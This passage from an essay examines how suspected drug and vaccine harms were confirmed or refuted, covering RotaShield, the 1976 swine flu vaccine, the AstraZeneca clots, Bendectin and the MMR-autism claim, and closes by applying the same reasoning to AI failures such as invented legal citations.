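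On 16 July 1999 CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination until November, though it acknowledged that the evidence did not prove the vaccine caused the illness. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm even if the vaccine turned out not to be the cause.

### How large was the risk?

The warning brought in many more reports. *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (2001) counted 98 confirmed cases by the end of 1999. Of these, 60 began within a week of vaccination, compared with 7 to 16 expected. Publicity can lead doctors to report a larger share of real cases, which explains much of the increase in reports. But it can't explain the excess over the expected number, because that number already assumed every case would be reported.

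*Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age born at the same hospitals. Of the patients, 17.2% had received RotaShield at some point, compared with 12.8% of the healthy infants. The difference is small because many of the vaccinated patients fell ill long after their doses, from the unknown causes that also affect unvaccinated infants. From 3 to 14 days after the first dose, the odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high as without the vaccine, with a margin of error from 10 to 49. A separate study of 463,277 children found 30 times the risk on days 3 to 7. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

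Researchers still disagreed about how many infants RotaShield had harmed. Murphy and colleagues estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Genome Biology's *Good news on rotavirus vaccine?* (2004) reported a consensus of about one in 10,000, but also that Lone Simonsen of the National Institutes of Health argued even this was misleading. Simonsen said that vaccinated children had no more intussusception over their first year than other children. On this view, RotaShield brought the condition on early in infants who would have had it later anyway.

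If RotaShield had merely brought forward cases that would have happened anyway, vaccinated infants should have had fewer cases in the following months. CDC replied that their risk more than three weeks after vaccination was the same as that of unvaccinated infants. But the study behind this reply included only 56,253 vaccinated infants, who would have had about 20 cases in a year at the background rate. If the vaccine had brought forward one case per 10,000 infants, five or six of those 20 would have been missing, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

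National or state totals don't settle the question any better. In *Effect of rotavirus vaccination programme on trends in admission of infants*, Simonsen, Morens and colleagues (2001) examined hospital records from ten states where about 28% of infants had received the vaccine. If the vaccine had caused intussusception in one in 10,000 recipients, total admissions for the condition would have risen by only 6% to 8%.

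The infants' age at vaccination mattered more. In *More on RotaShield and Intussusception* (2005), Simonsen, Viboud and colleagues found that infants aged at least 90 days received 38% of first doses but accounted for 80% of the cases linked to a first dose, so their risk per dose was six to seven times that of younger infants. Many of these older infants were catching up on a new vaccine. Simonsen and colleagues projected one case for every 11,000 to 16,000 infants if everyone had started at two months, as recommended.

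These arguments were about the size of the risk and whether the obstructions would have happened later without the vaccine. They left little doubt that RotaShield had triggered the obstructions when they occurred. The size of the risk still mattered a great deal for poorer countries. Where rotavirus killed many children, even the highest estimated risk might have been acceptable.

### Guillain-Barré syndrome in 1976

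Officials had faced a rarer illness and a much larger campaign in 1976, when the American government set out to vaccinate nearly everyone against swine influenza. Experts feared that the new strain might be as deadly as the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. More than 40 million people received the vaccine between 1 October and 16 December.

The illness was Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Weakness usually starts in the legs and spreads upwards, and it can stop a patient breathing. The Institute of Medicine's *Immunization Safety Review* reports that most estimates of its incidence are between one and two cases per 100,000 people a year, and that about two-thirds of cases follow an infection. Most patients recover, but 3–5% die.

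*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes how the first reports arrived. In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with the syndrome, having just learned of the possible link from a teaching tape. A CDC doctor expressed no interest in a single case, but Denton Peterson, who ran the state's immunisation programme, searched the medical literature and found earlier cases. Within a week Peterson had three more reports, two of them from a neurologist who had seen the same complication during training. Alabama then reported three cases, and New Jersey one.

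These reports were weak evidence. Minnesota vaccinated about 1.6 million adults during the campaign, and two to four of them would have developed the syndrome within six weeks by coincidence. At least two of the doctors who reported cases had already heard or believed that influenza vaccine could cause it.

CDC therefore asked neurologists about all their recent cases, whether or not the patients had been vaccinated. CDC's *Guillain-Barre Syndrome* (1976) gives preliminary rates from four states. There were 1.69 cases per million person-weeks among vaccinated people and 0.23 among unvaccinated people. A person-week is one person observed for one week. The rate was about seven times as high among vaccinated people, but there were only 39 cases, and the ratio varied from 1.3 in Colorado to 36 in Alabama.

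Not all the experts CDC consulted were convinced, but the feared pandemic had not arrived, so people would lose little protection if vaccination stopped. Officials also thought they could not ask people to consent to a risk nobody had measured, and they suspended the campaign on 16 December.

A nationwide search then found 1,098 people who had developed the syndrome between October and January. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979), by Schonberger and colleagues, reports that 532 had received the vaccine before they fell ill and 543 had not recently received it. Only about one American in five had been vaccinated, so the syndrome was more common among vaccinated people. Schonberger and colleagues estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations.

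Investigators in Michigan searched more thoroughly, according to the Institute of Medicine's review. They contacted neurologists, physical therapists and hospital record rooms, and rejected more than half of the 300 possible cases they found. In the six weeks after vaccination, adults developed the syndrome at a rate of 2.31 per million person-weeks, compared with 0.36 among unvaccinated adults. Michigan's 2.2 million vaccinated adults had 31 cases in those six weeks, when about five would have been expected at the unvaccinated rate.

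### Did publicity create the excess?

Most of the search for cases took place after the government had stopped the campaign and the reason was widely known. Doctors might therefore have been quicker to diagnose and report Guillain-Barré syndrome when a patient with weak legs had been vaccinated. The government also accepted liability for cases that began within ten weeks of vaccination, which gave patients a reason to seek the diagnosis. Kurland, Wiederholt and colleagues (1985) asked in the subtitle of *Swine influenza vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome* whether the epidemic was an artefact.

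The timing of the cases counts against the explanation that doctors were simply more likely to diagnose or report the illness in vaccinated people. Nationally, 52% of the vaccinated patients fell ill in the second or third week after the injection, and only 19% in the first and fourth weeks combined. If doctors had merely been inclined to blame a recent injection, they should have reported many cases from the first week. In Michigan, the rate among vaccinated people fell to 0.17 cases per million person-weeks from the seventh week onwards, below the rate among unvaccinated people. If vaccinated people had simply been more likely to get the diagnosis, their rate should have stayed higher.

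The patients' recent infections also suggest that the vaccine caused some cases. Nationally, 62% of the unvaccinated patients had been ill in the four weeks before the syndrome began, but only 33% of the vaccinated ones had. If the vaccine had played no part, the two figures should have been similar. If 62% of the coincidental cases among vaccinated people followed an illness, and none of the cases caused by the vaccine did, then the vaccine harmed about 250 of the 532 vaccinated patients. The estimate is rough because the unvaccinated patients were younger and may have caught more infections. Investigators in Ohio found a similar gap, but those in Pennsylvania found no significant difference.

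People who sued over the vaccine also disputed the national figures, and a court ordered the release of the data. Langmuir, Bregman and colleagues (1984), in *An epidemiologic and clinical evaluation of Guillain-Barré syndrome*, sorted the cases by extent of paralysis, without knowing who had been vaccinated. The severe cases among vaccinated people peaked two to three weeks after the injection, but the milder ones had no clear pattern in time. Many of the milder cases were therefore probably coincidences or wrong diagnoses. Langmuir and colleagues attributed 211 to 246 cases to the vaccine, depending on the background rate used, and estimated that it had multiplied the risk of severe disease by four to eight.

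*Reassessment of the association between Guillain-Barré syndrome and receipt of swine influenza* (Safranek, Lawrence and colleagues, 1991) tested the publicity theory most directly. Neurologists reviewed the records of 95 patients from Michigan and Minnesota without knowing who had received the vaccine. They rejected the diagnosis in 30% of the vaccinated patients and 29% of the unvaccinated ones, so doctors had not been more careless when they knew of an injection. The team, which included Kurland, also asked hospitals for cases that the original search had missed, and found three in each group. The original search had therefore found 93% of the confirmed vaccinated cases and 89% of the unvaccinated ones, which is far too small a gap to explain a sevenfold difference in risk. After these corrections, the risk in the first six weeks was 7.1 times the usual one, compared with 7.6 in the original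 study.

The hospital search could still have missed unvaccinated patients whose doctors had given them a completely different diagnosis. But this would explain the result only if doctors had missed most unvaccinated cases of a disease that causes paralysis.

Figures from the armed forces don't fit the other evidence as well. Military personnel received twice the civilian dose, yet only 13 developed the syndrome between October 1976 and January 1977. The average for other four-month periods was 17, and a fourfold increase in risk after vaccination would have produced about 31 cases. The age of military personnel may explain part of the shortfall. In CDC's preliminary data, vaccination made little difference at ages 18 to 24, with 3.9 cases per million among vaccinated people and 2.9 among others. At ages 25 to 44, the rates were 9.9 and 2.2.

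The Institute of Medicine concluded that the evidence "favors acceptance" of a causal link, one step below its highest category. NEJM Clinician notes that studies of later influenza vaccines found either no increase in risk or about one extra case per million vaccinations. Researchers have not established why the 1976 vaccine was more dangerous.

According to the Institute of Medicine, a single well-documented report most strengthened the case for a link between another vaccine, the one for tetanus, and Guillain-Barré syndrome. The report described someone who developed the syndrome again after another dose. Such a rechallenge is strong evidence, although a person who has had the syndrome once may be more susceptible to it than others.

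### Clots with too few platelets

In early 2021, doctors saw blood clots in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. This vaccine, like Johnson & Johnson's, uses a modified adenovirus to carry a coronavirus gene into the body's cells. Natural adenoviruses often cause colds.

Reports of ordinary clots would have been weak evidence against the vaccine. If one person in 1,000 has a clot each year, then among 20 million vaccinated people, about 770 would have one within two weeks by coincidence. The vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clotting disorders, according to *Benefits of COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca still outweigh the risks*, a notice from the Belgian regulator AFMPS.

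But some patients had clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, together with very few platelets. Platelets help blood to clot, so people with so few would normally be expected to bleed. The European Medicines Agency's statement of 18 March 2021, *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca*, described seven people with clots in many vessels at once and 18 with clots in the brain's veins, among about 20 million vaccinated. The agency had expected fewer than one case of clots in many vessels among people under 50 within two weeks of vaccination, and five had been reported. Even if it had expected one, the chance of five or more would be about one in 270.

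The European Medicines Agency said that a causal link between the vaccine and the clots was possible but not proven. COVID-19 itself often causes clots, so background rates from before the pandemic might have been too low for 2021. In *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), the agency lists 62 reports of clots in the brain's veins and 24 of clots in the veins of the abdomen as of 22 March. Eighteen of these patients had died.

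An antibody made the individual cases much more persuasive. The review *Vaccine-Associated Autoimmunity* describes how groups in Norway, Germany and the United Kingdom found antibodies in patients against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. Doctors already knew that heparin, a drug that prevents clots, could in rare cases cause similar antibodies. But according to *Anti-Platelet factor 4 immunothrombosis*, the antibodies in vaccinated patients typically attach to the protein by itself, while those caused by heparin attach to it when it is bound to heparin or a similar molecule.

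Doctors could now test a patient with a clot to distinguish this syndrome from the hundreds of coincidental clots. Hardly anyone develops such a clot, a low platelet count and this antibody without exposure to an adenovirus, so the expected number of coincidences fell almost to zero. No such test existed for intussusception or Guillain-Barré syndrome. When RotaShield caused a blocked bowel, the infant looked much like any other with that condition, so investigators had to compare groups.

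### How the antibody forms

The mechanism became clear only in 2026, long after regulators had acted. In *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, Wang, Schönborn and colleagues (2026) analysed antibodies from 21 patients and found them nearly identical. Antibodies they purified using protein VII, which lies inside the adenovirus, included the same type that attacked platelet factor 4. Part of protein VII resembles platelet factor 4 in shape and electrical charge.

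Immune cells mutate their antibody genes as they respond to an infection or a vaccine, which usually makes the antibodies fit their target better. In these patients, a mutation had changed one building block of the antibody from a positive to a negative charge. The antibody then attached strongly to the positively charged platelet factor 4. When Wang and colleagues reversed the mutation, the antibody attached less well to platelet factor 4 and better to the viral protein. The original antibody caused clots in 13 of 15 mice engineered to carry the human protein, and the antibody without the mutation caused them in 3 of 12.

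Two patients happened to have given blood a few weeks before they were vaccinated. Their earlier samples contained only harmless antibodies against platelet factor 4, except that one also had a trace of the mutated antibody. After vaccination, the mutated antibody dominated in both patients.

These findings also help explain why so few vaccinated people were harmed. Of 100 patients tested, 99 carried particular variants of an antibody gene, compared with an expected 20–60% of people, depending on ethnicity. To develop the illness, someone with such a variant must also acquire a specific mutation in an immune cell that recognises a specific part of protein VII. Wang and colleagues could not rule out that other conditions are also necessary.

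The antibody can also form after a natural infection. *Human Adenovirus B3 Induced VITT* (Irsara, Benainouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-year-old boy who developed clots in his pelvis and lungs about a week after a respiratory infection began. He had the same type of antibody with the same mutation, and the hospital found a natural adenovirus in a swab from his nose and throat. His case supports the proposed mechanism, but it also means that the antibody is evidence of exposure to an adenovirus, which may not have come from a vaccine. If a patient has recently had both a vaccine and a cold, doctors need to look for a natural adenovirus, much as the hospital on Réunion had to distinguish the chikungunya vaccine from the epidemic virus.

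## How often are case reports wrong, and what sets the true ones apart?

Thalidomide, practolol and RotaShield became famous because the doctors who suspected them were right. Finding out how often such suspicions are wrong means following up every report from a given period. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, did this for 1963, the year before Britain's yellow-card scheme began. Venning, a medical officer at the British health department, searched four leading British and American journals for first reports of a suspected reaction, and checked whether the doubtful ones were confirmed over the next 18 years, using textbooks, two literature databases and the department's files.

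Five of the 52 first reports came from planned studies. The other 47 were anecdotes, more than half of them about a single patient:

| Anecdotal first reports from 1963 | Number |
|---|---|
| Immediate reaction, such as collapse after an injection | 5 |
| Damage at or near the place where the product was applied | 4 |
| Known reaction to a drug, now seen with a new form or brand | 5 |
| Reaction returned on rechallenge | 5 |
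| Known pharmacology made the reaction likely | 8 |
| A very rare event repeated in several patients | 1 |
| Unconvincing at first, confirmed later | 7 |
| Unconvincing at first, still unconfirmed after 18 years | 12 |

Venning judged that the 28 reports in the first six groups were convincing when they were published. The repeated rare event was Fanconi syndrome, a kidney disorder, in five patients who had taken degraded tetracycline. Few people get the syndrome and few take degraded tetracycline, so five patients with both left little doubt that the drug was the cause.

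By this count 35 of the 47 reports, or 74%, were correct. But Venning accepted 28 of them because the arguments for them were good, and did not test them against later evidence. One concerned liver damage from the antidepressant phenoxypropazine, which nobody could check because the drug had left the market. The figure for the other 19 reports is better tested. They needed confirmation, and only seven got it. Confirmation was sometimes slow. After one report linked oral contraceptives to heart attacks, 13 years passed before controlled studies persuaded most doctors. A report of Anna's hepatitis would have been among the 19.

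### Twelve reports that nobody confirmed

Four of the 12 unconfirmed reports concerned conditions that are common in people who don't take the drug, such as hair loss in women on the pill. More reports of hair loss followed, but Venning rightly did not count them as confirmation, because many women lose hair anyway.

The other eight concerned rare conditions, and seven of those were blood disorders, each in one patient. Four patients had agranulocytosis and one had aplastic anaemia, two of the conditions that regulators now examine from the first report. Regulators may therefore have listed conditions that tend to produce false alarms (suspected harms that later evidence refuted or never confirmed). Venning offered another possibility, that the drugs did cause these disorders, but so rarely that nobody published a second case.

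We cannot tell which of these two explanations is right from eighteen years without further reports. Suppose two million people took one of the drugs in that time, and doctors reported 15% of serious reactions. If the drug destroyed the white blood cells of one user in a million, we would expect two cases and 0.3 reports, so there would be a 74% chance of no further reports. If it harmed one user in 10,000, we would expect 200 cases and about 30 reports, and it would be practically impossible for there to be none. With no further reports, the risk is probably below one in 100,000, so for most patients it matters little which explanation is right.

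These reports are a good reason to read such cases early, which is all that a list of designated medical events requires, but not to believe them right away. In the earlier example of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a first report about a new drug had about a 40% chance of being right. If that applied to the four cases of agranulocytosis and the one of aplastic anaemia, two would be real and three would be coincidences, but nobody could tell which. Venning suggested that blood specialists keep a register of every case of these disorders, whether or not anyone suspected a drug. Such a register would provide the comparison that the single reports lacked.

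### Most reports are never followed up

A later survey found that researchers seldom try to confirm a first report. *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Loke, Price and colleagues, 2006) took 63 suspected reactions that five medical journals had published in 1997 and looked for follow-up studies up to 2003. For 52 (83%), there had been no further detailed evaluation. Controlled studies supported the suspicion in three cases. Suspicions that nobody has tested may still be correct, so three in 63 is not a success rate.

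Warnings reached doctors haphazardly. Of the 48 drugs listed in two British reference books, one book added the suspected reaction for 15 and the other for seven. In each book, only one of the added reactions had been confirmed. Loke and colleagues concluded that published case reports were of limited value. Jeffrey Aronson, a member of the team, argued in the same year that a few reports prove causation by themselves and so need no follow-up study.

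The epidemiologist Stefan Russmann replied that they had judged case reports by the wrong standard. In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do* (2006), he judged case reports by whether they are the first to reveal most of the important reactions, and do so cheaply. On this view, a report that nobody follows up has still served its purpose, and the fault lies with those who should have studied it. Russmann agreed that more money should go to follow-up studies, perhaps from the budgets of the reporting systems.

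Russmann is right about the standard. In the older review, voluntary reports had detected and verified 14 of 18 important reactions, which supports the claim that case reports find them. But Russmann also wrote that published reports do all this "at no cost", while conceding that in rare instances they do more harm than good. A false report can do great harm when many people believe it before anyone checks it.

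### McBride's later warnings

William McBride, who wrote the 1961 letter about thalidomide, made two more accusations against drugs taken in pregnancy. In March 1972 he said that the antidepressant imipramine caused limb deformities in babies. The manufacturer promised a "re-examination of the facts", according to NZPA-Reuter's *Firm to look into drug's effects*, and the Australian authorities issued a warning.

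Days after the accusation, on 13 March, the British health secretary, Keith Joseph, told Parliament that Australia had withdrawn its warning after receiving corrected information (Hansard, 1972). The next day he explained that only one of the mothers in the reported cases was now said to have taken imipramine (Hansard, 1972).

Ananth's *Congenital Malformations with Psychopharmacologic Agents* describes McBride's evidence as three children whose mothers had taken imipramine or a similar drug, amitriptyline. It also describes the surveys that followed. In one, 120 of 196,784 newborns, or about one in 1,600, had missing or shortened limbs, and none of the mothers interviewed had taken an antidepressant. If 10,000 women took these drugs in early pregnancy, about six would have had such a baby by coincidence, so three cases would have been unremarkable even if the histories had been correct.

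A second survey found 168 affected babies. Records showed that 143 of the mothers had not taken this type of antidepressant and that one had taken amitriptyline. If 1% of pregnant women took such drugs and the drugs multiplied the risk by ten, we would expect about 13 users among those 144 mothers. The survey is therefore strong evidence against an effect anywhere near as large as thalidomide's, though it could easily have missed a doubling of the risk.

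Imipramine had caused malformations in rabbits, which made the accusation look more plausible than it was. The atmosphere after thalidomide also encouraged such claims. In December 1962 the Canadian authorities had announced eight malformations linked to the antipsychotic trifluoperazine. An examination of the cases found that two of the pregnancies had ended in miscarriage, several of the women had taken other drugs, and there was no further information on three. A later comparison found malformations in 1.1% of 480 pregnancies treated with the drug and 1.5% of 8,472 others.

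McBride's other target was Debendox, a treatment for morning sickness that Americans knew as Bendectin. It combined an antihistamine with vitamin B6 and, at first, a drug for cramps. At its peak in the 1970s, 30–35% of pregnant American women took it, according to Gilboa, Ailes and colleagues in *Antihistamines and Birth Defects*. A few doctors described malformed babies whose mothers had taken it, and parents sued.

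Case reports could prove almost nothing about a drug this popular. *Bendectin* (Brent, 1995) estimated that 30 million exposed pregnancies would produce about 10,000 babies with limb defects and 240,000 with heart defects by chance alone. Women also took the drug for morning sickness, which occurs in the weeks when the embryo's organs form, so the timing would look suspicious in nearly every case.

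The malformations had no common pattern either. Plaintiffs blamed the drug for cleft lips, club feet, deafness, a tumour and even inherited conditions, whereas thalidomide produced a recognisable group of defects. Brent testified for the manufacturer in four of these cases, so the review is not neutral, but anyone can check the list of injuries and the studies.

*Bendectin and birth defects*, by McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues, combined 16 cohort studies and 11 case-control studies. Lamm, too, had been an expert for the defence. With Bendectin, the risk of any malformation was 0.95 times the usual risk, with a margin of error from 0.88 to 1.04. For limb defects the ratio was about 1.1, also compatible with no effect. Limb defects did not become less common after the manufacturer stopped production in 1983, which is also evidence against an effect.

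Individual studies did sometimes find a link. One reported that the odds of heart defects were 1.8 times as high with the drug, but a later study that shared one of its authors found 1.09. Another examined 58 kinds of malformation in 31,564 Californian newborns and found that three were significantly more common after exposure. Brent quotes the investigators, Shiono and Klebanoff, as saying this was exactly the number expected by chance. That slightly overstates the expected number, because about half of all chance findings should make a drug look protective. On average, chance would produce one or two findings that made the drug look harmful, but it would still produce three or more about 18% of the time.

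McBride should have known how misleading such comparisons can be. McBride had found cleft palate in 4.4 babies per 1,000 among 1,125 women in Sydney who had taken cyclizine, another drug for nausea, compared with 0.78 per 1,000 among women who had not. But the rate was 3.6 among women who had nausea and took nothing for it, so almost all of the apparent effect disappeared when the cyclizine group was compared with them.

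McBride testified for the families suing over Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, while Widukind Lenz, who also discovered thalidomide's effects, testified for the manufacturer. McBride also published animal experiments, including one that gave marmosets 170 to 445 times the human dose. An Australian tribunal later found that he had deliberately falsified research on a different drug, scopolamine. In 2013, thirty years after Bendectin left the market, the FDA approved a version of it again.

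### Seizures after whooping-cough vaccine

In 1974 doctors at a London children's hospital described 36 children who had developed seizures or other neurological illness after a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and suspected the whooping-cough part. After heavy publicity, the share of British children who received the vaccine fell from around 80% to around 30%, and large epidemics of whooping cough followed.

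In these cases, healthy babies had a seizure within a day or two of an injection and then lost skills they had learned. No relative had severe epilepsy, and doctors could find no other cause.

A national study in the late 1970s gave the suspicion some support. Among the first 1,000 children with a serious acute neurological illness, 35 had received the vaccine in the previous week, compared with 34 of 1,955 healthy children. But the study counted long convulsions as well as brain disease, and the vaccine often caused a fever, which can bring on a convulsion in a small child. The dispute over whether the vaccine could cause permanent damage continued, because hardly any of the children with such damage had been vaccinated in the week before.

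Geneticists later found another explanation for many of these cases. *De-novo mutations of the sodium channel gene SCN1A in alleged vaccine encephalopathy* (Berkovic, Harkin and colleagues, 2006) examined 14 patients whose families or doctors had blamed a vaccine and whose first seizure had come within 72 hours of vaccination. Eleven had a mutation in SCN1A, a gene that nerve cells need to control their electrical activity. Such mutations cause Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that begins in the first year of life in babies who had been developing normally.

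The mutations also explained why the families had no history of epilepsy. In all nine cases where the team could test both parents, neither parent carried the mutation, so the mutation was new in the child. All eight patients with typical Dravet syndrome had a mutation, as did three of the four with a borderline form. The two patients with a different type of epilepsy had no mutation.

Some of these cases must follow a vaccine by coincidence. If a baby receives three doses, nine days of the first year fall within 72 hours of a dose. Dravet syndrome usually begins within a window of about 270 days, so roughly one case in 30 would begin in those nine days even if the vaccine had no effect. Berkovic and colleagues also chose patients whose seizures had begun soon after vaccination, so the short delay in their study is not evidence against the vaccine.

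The vaccine may still have triggered the first seizure in some of these children. McIntosh, McMahon and colleagues concluded in *Effects of vaccination on onset and outcome of Dravet syndrome* that vaccination might make the syndrome appear earlier, but they found no evidence that it changed how the children fared. There was a similar dispute over whether RotaShield only brought forward bowel obstructions that would have happened anyway, but with Dravet syndrome a blood test can identify the children who were going to fall ill.

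The 14 patients came from specialists, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, so their results do not show what share of all alleged injuries was genetic. Three of the 14 cases remained unexplained. In *Alleged cases of vaccine encephalopathy rediagnosed years later as Dravet syndrome*, Reyes, Hsieh and colleagues have since described five more children whose supposed vaccine injury turned out to be the same condition.

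### Twelve children and the MMR vaccine

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 colleagues published a paper in the Lancet about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. For eight of the children, parents or doctors linked the behavioural symptoms to the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). These symptoms had reportedly begun an average of about six days after the injection. The paper said it did not prove a link, but Wakefield told reporters that children should have the three vaccines separately.

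British children usually received MMR early in their second year, about when parents first notice signs of autism. Suppose 600,000 children are vaccinated each year, one in 200 is autistic, and the parents notice the first signs at a random time in the second year. About 115 children a year would then, by coincidence, show their first signs in the two weeks after the injection. A hospital known to be interested in the question could easily find eight of them.

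Several of the 12 families reached the hospital through campaigners against the vaccine, and a lawyer preparing a claim against the manufacturers was paying Wakefield. The journalist Brian Deer later compared the paper with the children's medical records. He found that five children whom the paper described as previously normal had shown signs of developmental problems before the vaccination. In others, the symptoms had begun months after it instead of days. Ten of the paper's 13 authors withdrew its interpretation in 2004, and the Lancet retracted the whole paper in 2010.

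The paper contained something like a rechallenge. One boy's development had reportedly slowed after a measles vaccine, and his mother described a striking decline the day after he received MMR three years later. But nobody had linked the first episode to a vaccine when it happened. Later claims that measles virus persisted in the bowels of autistic children also failed. In 2008 a team led by Mady Hornig at Columbia University tested tissue from 25 autistic children and 13 other children, all with bowel problems, and found traces of the virus in one child from each group.

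Danish records provided the comparison the paper lacked. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues reported on 537,303 children, of whom 82% had received MMR. The risk of autism among vaccinated children was 0.92 times that among the others, with a margin of error from 0.68 to 1.24. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues repeated the comparison with 657,461 children and narrowed the range to between 0.85 and 1.02. About 1% of those children were autistic, so even the top of that range would mean at most one extra case per 5,000 children. No study can exclude an effect much rarer than that, but the paper's 12 cases are not evidence of one.

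### Other beta-blockers after practolol

Once doctors knew what practolol had done, they began to suspect the other beta-blockers of causing similar harm. They reported rashes and retroperitoneal fibrosis, in which fibrous tissue grows behind the abdominal cavity and can block the tubes that drain the kidneys. The fibrosis seemed much like the peritonitis practolol had caused, and the suspicion was reasonable because the drugs affected the heart so similarly.

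Practolol had also caused an illness resembling lupus, so researchers tested people taking other beta-blockers for antinuclear antibodies, which are typical of lupus. *Antinuclear antibodies in patients receiving non-practolol beta-blockers* (1978) reports them in 7.0% of 767 patients treated for high blood pressure, compared with 2.4% of 2,470 healthy people. Patients on beta-blockers had the antibodies about as often as the other patients. The difference from healthy people came largely from methyldopa, another drug for high blood pressure. 13.0% of the patients who took it had the antibodies, compared with 3.8% of the rest. A doctor who knew only that many of these patients took beta-blockers might have blamed those drugs instead.

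The study measured antibodies, not disease, so it could not rule out a rare case of fibrosis. There are other reasons to doubt the fibrosis reports. Most cases of retroperitoneal fibrosis have no known cause, and beta-blockers were among the most widely used drugs in the world. If the disease affected one person in 200,000 each year, two million users would have ten coincidental cases a year. The disease can also come before the drug, because fibrosis can damage the kidneys and raise blood pressure, for which a doctor may then prescribe a beta-blocker.

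The better evidence was already available when the alarm began, since many patients had switched from practolol to another beta-blocker without trouble. The suspicion was partly right, because doctors now accept that several beta-blockers can make psoriasis worse. But no other beta-blocker is known to have caused practolol's combination of injuries to the skin, eyes and abdomen.

### Which features separate the true reports?

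The table compares the three proven harms with the five suspicions just described. "High risk" means at least one user in 100 was harmed. A "physical trace" means the damaged tissue contained the product itself or a mark that only the product could leave. "Claimed" means someone reported the feature but later checks did not support it.

| Product and suspected harm | Near-zero background | High risk in users | Distinctive pattern | Fitting time of onset | Physical trace | Rechallenge | Independent observers |
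|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proven** | | | | | | | |
| Thalidomide, limb defects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Practolol, skin, eyes and abdomen | Partly | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| RotaShield, bowel obstruction | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Refuted or unconfirmed** | | | | | | | |
| Imipramine, limb defects | No | No | No | Claimed | No | No | No |
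| Debendox, birth defects | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Whooping-cough vaccine, brain damage | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MMR, autism | No | No | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | No |
| Other beta-blockers, practolol's syndrome | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A near-zero background rate and a distinctive pattern best separate the proven harms from the false alarms. Thalidomide and practolol had both, at least in part, and once someone had checked the facts, none of the false alarms had either. A documented rechallenge is also strong evidence that the drug caused the harm, as it was for practolol's rashes and five of Venning's reports. None of the three proven harms left a physical trace of the product, so the lack of one is no reason to dismiss a suspicion. When investigators find a trace, as with kidney stones made of indinavir, it can be decisive.

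A plausible time of onset is a poor way to tell true reports from false ones. The timing fitted for Debendox and the whooping-cough vaccine because people receive them at an age or stage when the suspected illness tends to appear anyway. Agreement among independent observers is not much better. Cases that only one team can find are a warning sign, but doctors who have all read the same newspaper story are not really independent. Biological plausibility, one of Venning's criteria, is also unreliable. Imipramine deformed rabbits but was a false alarm in humans, and nobody could explain how thalidomide injured an embryo until decades after it was withdrawn.

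The number of cases doesn't show whether a report is right unless the background rate is known. Three men with a rare liver cancer were better evidence against vinyl chloride than 36 sick children were against the whooping-cough vaccine. The reporter's record can mislead too, since McBride was right about thalidomide but his later reports weren't reliable.

The case reports on RotaShield had the same characteristics as those on Debendox and the whooping-cough vaccine, but RotaShield did cause harm. Its timing was more precise, but comparing rates settled the question. Vaccinated infants had about 22 times the usual odds of a blocked bowel soon after the first dose, while the pooled ratio for Debendox was 0.95, which indicates no increase in risk. When a harm has no distinctive features, case reports can only prompt someone to compare how often it occurs with and without the drug.

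The table also assumes that the reports are accurate. In March 1972, before anyone checked what the mothers had taken, the imipramine cases would have looked more like the thalidomide cases than they do in the table. The MMR paper would have earned marks for its pattern and timing until someone read the children's records. So the first step is to confirm the exposure, the dates and the diagnosis from documents written before anyone suspected the product.

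These eight examples are a poor sample. They are famous partly because they make good lessons, and anyone who fills in the table already knows which reports proved right. The sample leaves out true harms with none of these features, because doctors seldom notice them, and it leaves out convincing reports that turned out to be wrong without causing a scandal. A fairer test would take every first report from a given year, ask people who don't know the outcome to mark its features, and compare the marks with what later studies found. Venning proposed something similar for the reports of 1964 to 1966. For the reports of 1997, the test would have had too few outcomes, because six years later nobody had properly studied five-sixths of them.

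## Which AI failures identify their own cause?

Some AI failures, like thalidomide's harm, have a near-zero background rate and a distinctive pattern. In May 2025, for example, a chatbot replied to a dog show photo with remarks about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The chatbot ran on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers first train it on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, and it picks up facts, styles and mistakes from this training data. They then give its answers scores, called rewards, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When people use the model, the company also puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, at the start of every conversation, usually hidden from the user.

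The company can also keep a transcript of what the system was told, what it wrote and what actions it took. Anna's doctor had only her memory and some notes to show what she had taken before her liver blood test came back abnormal.

Suppose a court filing cites a judgment that doesn't exist. Someone might claim that an AI system invented it, that ChatGPT in particular did, or that some part of ChatGPT's training or instructions caused the error. Each claim needs its own evidence, just as the tablets, the manufacturer and the impurity were separate questions with L-tryptophan.

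### Invented citations

Language models sometimes present invented material as fact, an error called hallucination. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of that year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

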